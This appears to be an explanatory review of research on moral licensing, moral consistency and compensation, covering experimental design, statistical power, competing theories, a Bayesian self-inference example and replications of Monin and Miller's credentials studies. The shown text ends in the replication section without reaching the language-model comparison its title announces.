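# How one moral or immoral act affects later behavior: licensing, consistency and self-concept, with a comparison to personas in language models

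## One moral act and the next: the question and how it is tested

Behavioral spillover is any effect that one behavior has on a later, different behavior. Moral psychologists study cases in which the first act is clearly good or clearly bad, because the effect could then run in either direction. For example, a woman volunteers at a community center on Saturday morning, and on her way home a charity collector asks her for money. She may give more readily than usual, since she has just seen herself acting generously. Or she may feel that she has done her share for the weekend and walk past. Researchers have reported both reactions.

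The idea that good acts lead to more good acts is old. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, and *The Price of Conscience*, a 2026 conference paper on charitable giving, still describes that claim as an open empirical question. Experiments on the idea go back to the 1960s, when psychologists began testing whether people who were first asked for a small favor would be more likely to grant a larger one, a technique known as foot-in-the-door. The opposite idea, that a good deed frees people to do something worse, became prominent only in the early 2000s. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 349 effects from both lines of work and noted that each pattern has mostly appeared in its own literature. A reader who knows only one of these literatures can easily think the question is settled.

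### The two-step experiment

To test whether one act, such as volunteering, affects a later one, such as donating, researchers randomly assign people to groups. One group does something morally good (or bad), a control group does something neutral, and then everyone gets the same opportunity to behave well or badly. Because the groups are random, a reliable difference in the second behavior counts as an effect of the first. Comparing volunteers with everyone else wouldn't show this, because generous people may volunteer and donate more even if volunteering doesn't affect donating.

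Participants may perform the first act, for instance by signing a petition or shopping in an online store that stocks mostly green products. They may instead recall one, usually by writing about a time when they helped someone, or imagine one, as when an experimenter tells them to picture themselves doing community service. Performing an act is closest to everyday behavior, but participants can refuse. If the researcher drops those who refused, the remaining participants are more willing on average than the control group, so the groups differ despite random assignment. Foot-in-the-door researchers reduce this problem by keeping the first request small enough that people tend to agree. Recall and imagination largely avoid the problem, but they require almost no effort or sacrifice from the participant in the laboratory.

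The second opportunity varies just as much. In some studies participants make choices about real money, such as whether to donate part of their pay or take more from an envelope than they earned. In others they choose between job applicants in a made-up scenario or rate how willing they would be to volunteer. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, argue that such ratings are ambiguous because people probably overstate their willingness to help. If people who have just recalled a good deed report less willingness than the control group, they may be behaving worse, or they may be answering more honestly, which would be one good act following another. Real choices are less open to this objection.

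Experimenters do not tell participants that the two steps are connected. Some present them as separate studies by separate research teams, so that the second choice seems to have a different audience. Most do not, so some participants may behave consistently just to avoid looking like hypocrites to the same experimenter.

### Four possible results

Two kinds of first act and two directions of change give four possible effects, apart from no effect at all.

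| First act | Then behaves worse than the control group | Then behaves better than the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good | **Moral licensing**: after volunteering, people give less to the collector | **Positive consistency**: after volunteering, people give more |
| Bad | **Negative consistency**: after cheating on one task, people cheat more on the next | **Moral compensation**: after cheating, people give more to charity |

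Some researchers call compensation "moral cleansing", and many group it with licensing as "moral balancing", since in both cases people switch direction.

All four terms are comparative. A volunteer who gives the collector five dollars shows licensing if she would have given ten had she not volunteered. Licensing can mean more bad behavior, such as cheating, or less good behavior, such as a smaller donation. Nobody can observe what the same person would have given without volunteering, so experiments compare group averages. If half the participants react with licensing and the other half with equally strong consistency, the two effects cancel and the experiment shows no average difference.

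Researchers also divide spillover by how alike the two acts are. Spillover within a domain involves two acts of the same moral kind, as in an experiment described by Ferguson and colleagues that induced people to recycle and then measured their support for a campus environmental fund. Spillover across domains involves acts of different kinds, as when people buy green products and then get a chance to cheat for money. The distinction matters because the main explanations of licensing and consistency make different predictions for the two cases, but it can be hard to apply. Giving an afternoon to a food bank and giving money to cancer research could count as the same domain because both are charity, or as different domains because one involves labor and the other cash. When Blanken and colleagues had two people independently sort studies into same-domain and different-domain, their agreement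 was only 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.92 or higher for the other features they coded.

### Why the control group has to be neutral

Many experiments have compared a group that starts with a good act to a group that starts with a bad one, without including a neutral group. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, call these "donut" designs because the middle is missing, and conclude that they leave it unclear whether licensing occurred.

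Suppose people who start with a good act donate $2 less on average than people who start with a bad act, and a neutral group would have given $5. If the averages are $3 after the good act and $5 after the bad act, the effect is pure licensing, because the good act lowered donations and the bad act did nothing. Averages of $5 and $7 would mean pure compensation, and $4 and $6 would mean both effects are present. With $6 and $8, the good act raised donations, which is positive consistency, and the bad act raised them even more. The gap is $2 in all four cases, so it can't distinguish them without the neutral group. Equal donations don't show that the acts had no effect either, since both groups may have moved away from the baseline by the same amount.

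In one experiment from *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014), 940 Americans online wrote a story about themselves using positive, negative or neutral words. They then stated how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to charity. The negative group offered more than the positive group (p = .044), which would have looked like licensing in a donut design, where there is no neutral group. But the positive group did not differ from the neutral group (p = .729), whereas the negative group offered more than the neutral group (p = .020), so the gap came from compensation rather than licensing. The evidence for compensation is itself thin, because the effect appeared on only one of two measures in this experiment and in neither of the same researchers' two smaller experiments.

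It is less clear how much this problem has distorted the literature. About a fifth of the 91 comparisons that Blanken and colleagues collected in 2015 used a negative control. Their average effect was 0.30 (in units explained below), almost the same as the 0.31 for comparisons with a neutral control. If bad acts prompt people to make amends, the gap should have been larger with a negative control, so compensation may be weaker than early experiments suggested. Blanken and colleagues also suggest that people who struggle to remember doing anything bad may conclude that they are rather decent, so that the "bad" condition works like a good one. Either way, we cannot tell from equal averages across different studies what produced the gap in a particular donut study.

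The same caution applies to claims about when licensing turns into consistency. Researchers have proposed many moderators, meaning conditions that change the size or direction of an effect, such as whether people think about a recent good deed or a distant one. They often found a reliable difference between two such conditions, but that alone doesn't show a switch from licensing to consistency, because two conditions can differ when only one of them, or neither, differs reliably from the baseline. Mullen and Monin found almost no study with reliable licensing in one condition and reliable consistency in another.

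### Effect size, power and publication bias

Donations are measured in dollars and cheating in test answers, so researchers convert results to a common scale. The effect size d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Some papers report g, which is d corrected slightly for small samples. In studies of a first good act, a positive value means licensing and a negative value means consistency.

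Suppose that donations have a standard deviation of $10 and that the control group gives $12 on average. In a famous early licensing experiment, the effect was d = 0.87, which would mean that people who have just done a good deed give $8.70 less than the control group. The average effect over many licensing studies is d = 0.31, or $3.10 less. In a large multi-laboratory repetition of the early experiment, it was d = 0.15, or $1.50 less.

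Detecting a small effect requires a large study. How large depends on the desired statistical power, which is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, using a two-sided test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

With n people in each group, the difference between the two means, measured in standard deviations, has a standard error of √(2/n), which is the typical amount by which chance shifts the estimate. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect, d, must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7/d², or roughly 16/d², people per group, so halving the effect quadruples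 the number of people needed.

| True effect (d) | Donation gap in the example | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with only 21 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | $8.70 | about 21 | about 80% |
| 0.31 | $3.10 | about 165 | about 17% |
| 0.15 | $1.50 | about 700 | about 8% |

A researcher who trusted the early result and recruited 21 people per group would have a good chance of detecting the effect if d were really 0.87, but would miss it more than nine times out of ten if d were 0.15.

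Studies have mostly been too small. Blanken and colleagues calculated that the ones in their collection had on average 28% power to detect an effect of 0.31. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reran a random sample of licensing experiments with more participants. The original studies had median power of 58.6% to detect the effects they had reported, and 11.1% to detect the effects found in the reruns. Only a quarter of them reached 80% power for their own reported effects. The 11.1% is probably the more informative figure, though it may be somewhat too low, because the reruns all took place online, sometimes years later, and some of the materials may have become less effective.

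Low power makes researchers miss real effects and overestimate the ones they detect. With 21 people per group, a result is significant only if the observed d is above about 0.6. If the true d is 0.15, every significant licensing result from a study of that size overstates the effect at least fourfold, while studies that estimate it accurately look like failures. When those studies go unpublished and the significant ones appear in journals, the published record exaggerates the effect even if every researcher was honest. This overrepresentation of significant results among the studies that can be found is called publication bias.

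One way to look for publication bias is to draw a funnel plot, in which each study is a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical. Large studies should sit close together near the true value at the top, with small ones scattered widely below them and about evenly to both sides. If the lower corner on the side of weak or contrary results is nearly empty, small studies with such results are probably missing.

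Researchers can also ask colleagues for unpublished work and compare it with what was published. Blanken and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in 57 published comparisons and 0.11 in 34 unpublished ones. Publication bias would produce a gap in this direction, but 20 of the 34 unpublished comparisons came from Blanken and colleagues' own experiments, so the gap may partly reflect one laboratory's methods being poor at producing licensing. Still, a new experiment planned around the published average of 0.43 would recruit about 85 people per group, while an effect of 0.11 would require more than 1,300 per group.

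## Theories of why a first act changes a second

An average effect near zero may hide licensing in some people and situations and consistency in others. To test for this, researchers need a theory that predicts which people and situations will show each effect. Psychologists have proposed several theories, but Ferguson and colleagues note that almost all of them explain only one of the two effects. Licensing theories don't explain why foot-in-the-door requests work, and consistency theories don't explain why a volunteer would walk past the charity collector.

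### Moral credits

The earliest account of licensing comes from the psychologist Mordecai Nisan, who proposed around 1990 that people keep a rough moral balance. A good act raises a person's moral self-image, which is how moral she thinks she is at a given moment. She only needs that image to be high enough for her to feel comfortably moral. If a morning of volunteering raises it above that level, she can walk past a charity collector without giving and still feel like a decent person. A bad act leaves it below that level and gives her a reason to make up the difference, so the same mechanism would explain both licensing and compensation.

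Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, compare moral licensing to a bank account, in which good deeds are deposits and bad deeds are withdrawals. On this view, someone who volunteers and then declines to donate knows that giving would be better but feels that she has earned the right not to.

Early versions of the credits account set no limits on when licensing should occur. Researchers later proposed that people hold back when the second act would make them look like hypocrites, which happens when it is plainly wrong and in the same domain as the good act. A man who campaigns against drunk driving would not feel free to drive home drunk, though he might feel free to be rude to a waiter. The account now predicts no effect for blatant wrongs in the same domain, and licensing everywhere else. The support for this limit is indirect. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2010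 study by Effron and Monin in which people judged someone else's misdeeds after hearing about that person's good deeds. They were more forgiving of ambiguous misdeeds, and of blatant ones in a different domain, but they condemned blatant misdeeds in the same domain and called the person a hypocrite. People may judge their own misdeeds more strictly or more leniently.

The account is also vague about amounts. Good deeds are supposed to offset bad ones of similar size, but nobody has worked out how to compare the sizes of different deeds, such as volunteering at a food bank and making an unkind remark. Without a way to compare them, almost any size of licensing effect is compatible with the theory.

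### Moral credentials

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, proposed that a good act changes what a later act seems to mean. In one of their scenarios, a participant plays the police chief of a small town where hostile white officers recently drove a Black colleague to resign. The chief is hiring a deputy and must say whether the job would suit a white person better, a Black person better, or both equally. Preferring a white deputy could come from concern about the working conditions or from racism. Most people would avoid that answer for fear that it would seem racist. But someone who has just chosen a Black applicant for an unrelated job has evidence that she isn't racist. Her preference now seems to come from concern about the working conditions, so she can state it without feeling, or expecting to look, prejudiced.

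The credentials account requires a second act that could be innocent and a first act that helps show whether it is. It predicts no effect when the second act is blatantly wrong, because no track record can make such an act look harmless. It also predicts no effect when the first act comes from a different domain. Having shown that you aren't sexist may make it easier to favor a man for a job, but it doesn't make theft look innocent.

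Credits and credentials often predict the same behavior, but Merritt and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart. Researchers could ask people how bad the second act is. If a good deed earns credits, people who have done one should judge the act as harshly as anyone else but feel more comfortable doing it, whereas if it acts as a credential, they should judge the act less harshly. Researchers could also give people repeated chances to do something doubtful. Each doubtful act should use up some credit and make a person feel a little worse about herself, whereas credentials should cover any number of such acts as long as each has an innocent interpretation. When Merritt and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2010, most of the data fitted both accounts.

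The credits and credentials theories also differ on self-concept. Reimers, Lasarov and Hoffmann (2022), in *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective*, describe the moral self-concept as rising and falling with each deed under credits, and as staying the same under credentials. So if a researcher finds licensing but no change in how moral people feel they are, the licensing may still be real and have come from credentials.

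Many researchers treat credits and credentials as complementary mechanisms. That is plausible, but it makes either one harder to refute. If licensing appears where credentials can't operate, such as across unrelated domains, researchers can attribute it to credits instead. The credentials account still predicts licensing when the two acts share a domain and the second is ambiguous.

Not every good act seems to work as a credential. In *Moral Credentialing by Association*, Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues (2010) study credentials that people acquire through ties to racial minorities, and emphasize close relationships that people have chosen themselves. This fits the credential account, because choosing a friend is better evidence of someone's attitudes than being assigned a coworker.

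People may also collect credentials on purpose. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) told some participants that they would soon have to do something that could look racist, such as turning down a Black job applicant. Those participants first tried to establish that they weren't racist. Outside the laboratory, a good deed followed by a bad one therefore doesn't show that the good deed caused the bad one, because the person may have planned the bad deed first and done the good one to gain credentials. Experiments rule this out with random assignment, which records of daily life lack.

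### Reputation with observers

Credits and credentials can both explain licensing when only the volunteer knows about her good deed. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) develop an alternative in which licensing depends on how other people judge her. Someone who does good in public earns a good reputation, and observers judge her next actions less harshly because of it. Behaving perfectly all the time takes effort and resources. Once her reputation is secure, she can save some of both by being slightly less generous, with little risk to her standing. Rotella and colleagues expect the drop in generosity to be modest, since the second act shouldn't reveal more about her to observers than the first did. Observers might excuse a food bank volunteer for making a small donation, but not for embezzling from the food bank.

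If licensing is about how people appear to others, unobserved people should show little or none of it, whereas if it is about self-image, being watched should make little difference. This matters for interpreting the replications, because many of the original experiments were run face to face and many of the replications were run online. Rotella and colleagues found larger licensing effects in studies where others could see participants' decisions, although those studies may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

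Experiments have given conflicting results on whether licensing depends on reputation. A reputation only helps with people who know about it, so if licensing worked only through reputation, a person whose second audience never saw her good deed should get no license from it. Ferguson and colleagues report that Monin and Miller found licensing even when the two acts seemed to have unrelated audiences. In a 2014 study by Kristofferson and colleagues, licensing occurred only when both acts were public, and a private first act led to consistency. The same year, Greene and Low reported licensing only when the second act was private. Reputation alone does not easily explain Monin and Miller's result or Greene and Low's. Perhaps Monin and Miller's participants thought they could mention their earlier choice if challenged, but that is a guess.

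### Self-perception

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people learn about their own attitudes partly as an outsider would, by observing what they do and in what circumstances. This account can explain positive consistency, in which one good act leads to another. For example, a woman gives money to a charity and concludes that she is the kind of person who gives to charity. When the next collector asks, she gives again, because she wants a stable view of herself or because that conclusion guides her when she is unsure what to do.

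The first step closely resembles moral credentials, because in both accounts the woman takes her act as evidence about her character and reaches a flattering conclusion. In this account she then uses that conclusion to decide how to behave, whereas in the moral credentials account it frees her from having to prove anything.

Self-perception should have no effect when the first act reveals little about the person. The act may have taken no effort, like signing a petition that a friendly stranger holds out, which almost anyone would do. Or circumstances may explain it, as when an employer pays or orders people to volunteer. Self-perception should also have no effect across domains, because learning that you care about the environment tells you little about whether you would steal.

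Foot-in-the-door researchers face a trade-off because the small first requests that nearly everyone agrees to may be too small for people to infer much about themselves from agreeing. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Jerry Burger in which larger first requests tended to produce more consistency, as self-perception theory would predict. It is harder to establish whether a changed view of oneself causes the effect, because that requires experiments that measure or manipulate that view.

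### Cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance also explains consistency, but through discomfort. People feel uneasy when two of their thoughts clash, and they reduce the unease by changing whichever thought or action is easiest to change. Suppose someone argues for honesty in a meeting and then fills in an expense claim. Padding the claim would clash with what she just said, and she can avoid the clash by filling it in honestly.

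She could also avoid it by deciding that everyone pads expenses. This option matters more when the first act was wrong, because she can't undo the act. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell another person that a very dull task had been enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Unlike $20, $1 wasn't a good enough reason to lie, so the students who received it seem to have reduced the clash by changing their opinion of the task. Bem objected that discomfort wasn't needed to explain the result. An observer who sees someone praise a task for $1 would infer that he liked it, and the student could infer the same about himself.

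Self-perception theory and dissonance theory differ most about moral conduct when a good act fits what a person already believes. In self-perception theory, the act can still strengthen her view of herself. Dissonance theory predicts little change from such an act because nothing clashes, but it does predict an effect when she is tempted to do the opposite. It also predicts no effect if she had no real choice about the first act or had an ample outside reason for it. After a wrong act, dissonance theory doesn't predict whether later behavior will get better or worse. A person who has cheated can relieve her discomfort by making amends, which is compensation, or by concluding that cheating is fine, which makes it easier to cheat again.

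### Moral identity, and five themes in the evidence

The accounts so far explain either licensing or consistency after a good act. Effron and Conway (2015) tried to explain both in *When virtue leads to villainy*. They suggest that licensing is most likely when people take a good deed as evidence that they are not immoral, but not that morality is a core part of who they are. The man who returns a lost wallet may feel free to keep the extra change at the next shop if he thinks "I'm no thief", but if he thinks "honesty is what I stand for", keeping it would go against something he cares about.

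According to Ferguson and colleagues, Effron and Conway also named the conditions that favor each result. People should focus on the deed, and so show licensing, when they think about what they did and its immediate results, see the act as progress toward a goal, made no sacrifice to do it, or are too tired to connect it with who they are. They should focus on their identity, and so act consistently, when they think about their values, see the act as commitment to a goal, made a sacrifice to do it, or have the energy to reflect. Unlike self-perception theory, this account doesn't assume that people infer their identity from the act, because the situation can bring to mind an identity they already have. The account doesn't clearly predict zero effect, except perhaps when attention to the deed and attention to identity balance out.

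Construal level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. In a study described by Reimers and colleagues, participants who sorted objects for an imagined camping trip used fewer, broader categories if they pictured the trip a year away rather than next weekend. Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, applied the idea to moral memories. Remembering moral or immoral deeds concretely led people to compensate for them, while remembering them abstractly led to consistency, including in an experiment where participants could donate real money. The likely reason is that people who remember a good deed abstractly think about being a helpful person, while those who remember it concretely think about the work they did that afternoon. But the comparison for recent deeds that Ferguson and colleagues describe had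 no neutral group, only people who recalled good acts and people who recalled bad ones, so it can't separate licensing from compensation.

Mullen and Monin sorted the wider set of proposed conditions into five themes. The first is construal level, or whether a person thinks abstractly or concretely. The second is whether she sees the first act as progress or commitment. If she regards recycling as progress toward being green, she may feel that she can ease off, but if she regards it as a sign of commitment, she has a reason to continue. The third is identification, since people who already identify strongly with the cause should be less inclined to ease off. The fourth is value reflection, or whether the first act seems to express her values, which is more plausible if it required sacrifice or was private than if it was easy or won her praise. The fifth is the ambiguity of the second act,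 with licensing more likely when that act has an innocent explanation.

Together, the themes suggest that people act consistently when they connect the first act with their values, and that licensing occurs when they think about what they have accomplished, provided the second act doesn't openly threaten an identity they cherish. This summary is useful, but Mullen and Monin built it from existing studies. To test it in a new experiment, researchers would have to establish beforehand which way participants will think about the first act.

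### Where the predictions differ

The table shows what each account predicts after a good first act. A dash means the account makes no clear prediction. The dissonance row applies Festinger's general theory, since he wasn't writing about licensing.

| Account | Domain of the two acts | Ambiguity of the second act | Cost of the first act | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral credits | Licensing across domains; within a domain only if the second act is ambiguous | Licensing if ambiguous; if blatant, only across domains | Larger deeds should offset larger wrongs | One audience for both acts may suppress licensing, through fear of hypocrisy |
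| Moral credentials | Licensing within a domain; no effect across domains | Licensing if ambiguous; no effect if blatant | — | — |
| Reputation | — | More licensing if ambiguous | — | Licensing if observed; little or none if not |
| Self-perception | Consistency within a domain; no effect across domains | — | Consistency if costly; no effect if trivial | — |
| Dissonance | Consistency if the second act would contradict the first | Weaker if the act is easy to explain away | Consistency if freely chosen; no effect if pay or orders explain the act | A public first act is harder to disown |
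| Moral identity | — | — | Consistency if costly; licensing if costless | — |

Some of these predictions contradict each other, which should make the accounts easy to test. For a trivial good deed, self-perception theory predicts no effect, while Effron and Conway predict licensing. For a costly good deed followed by a chance to cheat in an unrelated domain, the credentials account predicts no effect, the credits account predicts licensing, and Effron and Conway predict consistency.

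Few experiments have tested the conditions against each other. Ferguson and colleagues found only one study of people's own behavior that deliberately varied how ambiguous the second act was, and none that varied both ambiguity and domain. To compare across studies, they had to use proxies. They counted withholding a good act, such as a donation, as ambiguous and committing a bad one as blatant, because people generally judge omissions more leniently. They also treated performing an act as taking more effort than imagining one, though they acknowledged that some acts are easy to perform.

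Rotella and colleagues measured ambiguity differently, on a four-point scale of how much an act reveals about character. They placed charitable donations near the unambiguous end. They rated choosing a white job applicant over an equally qualified Black one as most ambiguous, although under Ferguson and colleagues' rule it would seem to count as a bad act and therefore as blatant. So the two reviews can classify the same experiment in opposite ways. If neither finds the predicted pattern, either the theories or the classification may be wrong.

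It is similarly hard to tell whether two acts belong to the same domain. Reimers and colleagues argue that consumers draw their own boundaries between categories, sometimes to suit themselves. Someone who has started cycling to work may count beef for lunch as a separate matter on one day and as part of her carbon footprint on another. If people choose the boundary after seeing the temptation, a researcher can't classify the two acts as same-domain or different-domain in advance. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that no current theory readily explains their pooled results, and these measurement problems may be part of the reason.

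### A formal model: inferring one's values from one's acts

In "Identity, Morals, and Taboos" (2011), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model a person who cares about who she is but isn't sure who that is. She places a lasting value, v, on something such as helping others or loyalty to her family. This value is either high or low, and before she acts she believes it is high with probability ρ. When she acts, she has a fairly direct sense of how much she cares. Later she may no longer have access to that feeling, but she remembers what she did and infers her values from it, much as Bem described.

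Because she knows that she will do this, the act has a second payoff. Besides its direct benefit it is an investment in what she will later believe about herself. She may value that belief because it feels good, or because believing in a cause helps her to resist temptation. Leaving out the second motive and simplifying the notation, she performs the good act when

b(v) + λ · s · A · [v̂(1) − v̂(0)] ≥ c

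Here c is the cost of the act, and b(v) is its direct benefit to her, which is larger when v is higher. The term in brackets is the value she will infer if she remembers doing the act, v̂(1), minus the value she will infer if she remembers not doing it, v̂(0). This difference matters more when she is more likely to have to rely on her memory of the act (λ), when she cares more about the belief (s), and when she has more at stake in it (A). A might be the years she has already put into a marriage or a religious community.

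What a person infers about her values from an act has to match how people actually behave. If people with high and low values are equally likely to perform the act, and some of each refuse, she learns nothing about her values from her choice, and the bracket is zero. If everyone performs it, she learns nothing from remembering that she did too, but she could still take a refusal as a sign of low values, and she may go along just to avoid that. If mostly people with high values perform it, doing so is good news about her own values, and she has a reason to give something up to do it.

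In the identity-investment model, a person has the strongest incentive to prove to herself that she cares about acting morally when she is unsure whether she does. If she is almost certain that she cares, she has little to gain from proving it, and if she is almost certain that she doesn't, she has little hope of changing her mind. A good act that takes her from unsure to confident therefore reduces her incentive to do another, which is licensing. If she started with a low opinion of herself, the same act can make her unsure and increase the incentive, which is consistency. A bad act can make a confident person doubt herself and try to repair her self-image, or can lower a less confident person's opinion of herself so far that she gives up.

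A first good act can also raise A, because the person now has more invested in being good. This makes further good acts more likely, which Bénabou and Tirole call escalating commitment. The two influences can oppose each other, so the model makes no single prediction about what follows a good deed.

This flexibility lets the model explain how licensing, consistency, compensation and giving up could all come from one process of self-inference. But unless researchers measure beforehand how sure people are of their own values (ρ), they can fit almost any result afterwards by assuming the right starting point. A real test would measure ρ first and then check whether people who are confident of their values show licensing and people who are unsure show consistency.

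### A worked illustration with two types of people

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Suppose caring types help with probability 0.8 when asked, and other types help with probability 0.4. A woman doesn't know which type she is and gives each a probability of 0.5. The chance that she helps is then the average of 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.60.

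Now she helps. By Bayes' rule, her belief becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

The effect of several acts is easier to follow using odds. She is twice as likely to help if she is the caring type (0.8 against 0.4), so each time she helps, the odds that she is caring double. She is a third as likely to refuse if she is the caring type (0.2 against 0.6), so each refusal cuts those odds to a third of what they were.

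| What she has done | Odds of caring to other type | Belief that she is caring |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| Helped | 2 : 1 | 0.67 |
| Refused | 1 : 3 | 0.25 |
| Helped, then refused | 2 : 3 | 0.40 |
| Helped, then refused twice | 2 : 9 | 0.18 |

Her next act depends on how she uses the belief. If she simply acts as it predicts, helping once raises her chance of helping again from 0.60 to about 0.67 (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.4), which is positive consistency. Refusing once lowers her chance of helping to 0.50, which is negative consistency.

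Suppose instead that helping is a nuisance, and she only wants to keep her belief above 0.35. If she has done nothing yet, refusing would lower it to 0.25, so she has to help. If she has already helped, refusing leaves it at 0.40, so she can refuse. This is licensing, because she helps less than she would have without the first good act. A second refusal would lower her belief to 0.18, so the first good act allows her exactly one refusal, as in the bank account of the credits theory, although she has only drawn conclusions from her own behavior.

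The same rule produces compensation if her standard is lower, so that she is content with any belief above 0.20. With no history, she can refuse and end up at 0.25, so a good deed gives her no extra freedom. But after one refusal, another would take her to 0.10, so she has to help. In this example, compared with someone who has not yet acted, a person with high standards shows licensing and a person with low standards shows compensation.

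How much an act changes a person's belief about herself also depends on what she believed beforehand, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. If her starting belief is 0.5, her belief after helping differs by 0.42 from her belief after refusing. The difference is 0.11 if she starts at 0.95 and 0.08 if she starts at 0.05.

Finally, suppose that her boss orders her to help and both types would obey. Helping is then equally likely from either type, so her belief stays at 0.50. She responds to the next request as she would have without the first, whichever way she uses her belief.

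In every case where she helped by choice, her self-concept rose from 0.50 to 0.67. This increase made her more likely to help if she used the belief as a guide, but left her free to refuse if she only tried to keep it above a minimum. A researcher who measured only the change in her self-concept could not tell which effect the change would have.

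## Laboratory experiments on licensing and their replications

The theories allow for either licensing or consistency, so the case for licensing depends on experiments. Monin and Miller published the first three in 2001. Over the next decade, other psychologists reported that people behaved worse after describing their good traits, buying green products or remembering a good deed. When researchers repeated these experiments, usually with many more participants, most of the effects shrank or disappeared.

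### Rejecting sexist statements

In the first experiment, a woman approached undergraduates on the Princeton campus and asked them to fill in an anonymous two-page survey, which 200 completed. Monin and Miller gave one group five statements about "most women", such as that most women need a man to protect them, and asked whether each was right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements with "some women" in place of "most women", which made them harder to reject. A third group saw no statements. Everyone then imagined managing a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen, and rated whether the job suited one gender better on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant much better for men.

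Students rejected an average of 4.15 of the five "most" statements, but only 2.49 of the "some" statements. Men who had judged the "most" statements then favored a man more strongly, averaging 5.1, compared with 4.4 for those who had judged the "some" statements and 4.6 for those who had judged none. The women's averages were 4.4, 4.3 and 4.4, so the statements made no difference to them. Monin and Miller hadn't predicted a difference between the sexes. They suggested that the blatant "most" statements had insulted the women, some of whom complained about them.

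Monin and Miller tested whether merely reading blatantly sexist statements had made the men more sexist. They had another 39 men read the statements and rate how ambiguous they were, without judging them right or wrong. These men had no chance to reject the statements, and the wording didn't affect their answers about the job.

The effect size of 0.87 that people quote for this experiment is the difference between the "most" and "some" groups among men, and it is based on 56 people. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an effect size of 0.10 for women.

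Fifteen years after the original, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) tested ten psychological effects, including this one, on students from 20 North American institutions and on an online sample. The credentials experiment had 3,134 participants. In the planned analysis, Ebersole and colleagues found no sign that credentials affected men more than women, as they had in the original (p = .985). After seeing the results, they added a test for an effect across men and women combined and found a small one (p < .001, d about 0.15).

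In *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), Monin replied that his theory had predicted only an effect of credentials, and that the difference between men and women had been unexpected. The reply is fair, because it makes little sense to count it against a theory when a result it didn't predict fails to replicate. A p-value this low is also unlikely to come from adding one more test.

The drop from 0.87 to 0.15 also exaggerates how much the effect shrank, because the first number covers only men and the second covers everyone. For both sexes together, the original effect converts to a d of about 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The replication estimate is about a third as large and lies inside that interval. About one in seven of the project's separate samples reached significance, and all of those showed licensing. A true effect of 0.15 should produce roughly this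 result, since the average sample had about 75 people per group and therefore about 15% power.

This effect replicated, but it may not be pure licensing. Ebersole and colleagues compared only the "most" and "some" groups, and the "some" group isn't neutral. If its members accepted about half of the statements, as at Princeton, they may have felt some need to show that they weren't sexist, so part of the gap could be compensation. In the original study, the gap between the "most" and "some" groups was 0.7 points, and 0.5 of that separated the "most" group from men who saw no statements. This rough comparison suggests that licensing accounted for most of the gap at Princeton, but the replication can't show whether that is still true.

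### Hiring the best applicant

Monin and Miller's second experiment used a first act that was less likely to offend. They asked 132 undergraduates to choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant had the highest grades, had studied economics and came from a prestigious university. This star applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some participants and a white man for the control group. The other four applicants were always white men. Participants then answered either the question about the cement company or the one about the police department with hostile white officers.

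Participants who had seen a female or Black star favored a man or a white person more in the second task (4.8) than the control group did (4.4). This time the effect was similar for men and women, and for the race and gender versions. Xiao and colleagues put the effect at d = 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.79.

The first choice may not show anything about prejudice. Monin and Miller acknowledged that it wasn't strong evidence of a lack of prejudice, since rejecting the best candidate would have been self-defeating. They concluded that people treat a very small good deed as proof of great virtue. A reviewer for Peer Community In Registered Reports, which reviews research plans before the data exist, doubted that the task makes sense at all. The reviewer argued that someone who wants to hire the best person, and finds that the best person is Black, hasn't taken a stand against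 racism by hiring him. Because the choice is so uninformative, its effect fits the credentials account less well than it first appears to.

The third experiment tested whether the license depends on the audience. In one condition, a second experimenter arrived after the hiring task and asked participants to fill in his own questionnaire, which contained the police scenario. They had no reason to think he knew whom they had hired. They still favored a white officer (4.8) about as much as participants who did both tasks for the same experimenter (4.9), while the control group averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly protect people's view of themselves. But each of the three conditions had only ten participants. With groups that small, two averages can look the same even when the true difference is almost a full standard deviation, so the result is weak evidence that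 the audience doesn't matter.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the second experiment online in 2023 with 932 Americans, whose average age was 41. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before data collection and couldn't reject the paper for disappointing results. Participants typed the name of the applicant they wanted and had to answer comprehension questions about the second scenario. About 81% chose the star, close to the 83% at Princeton.

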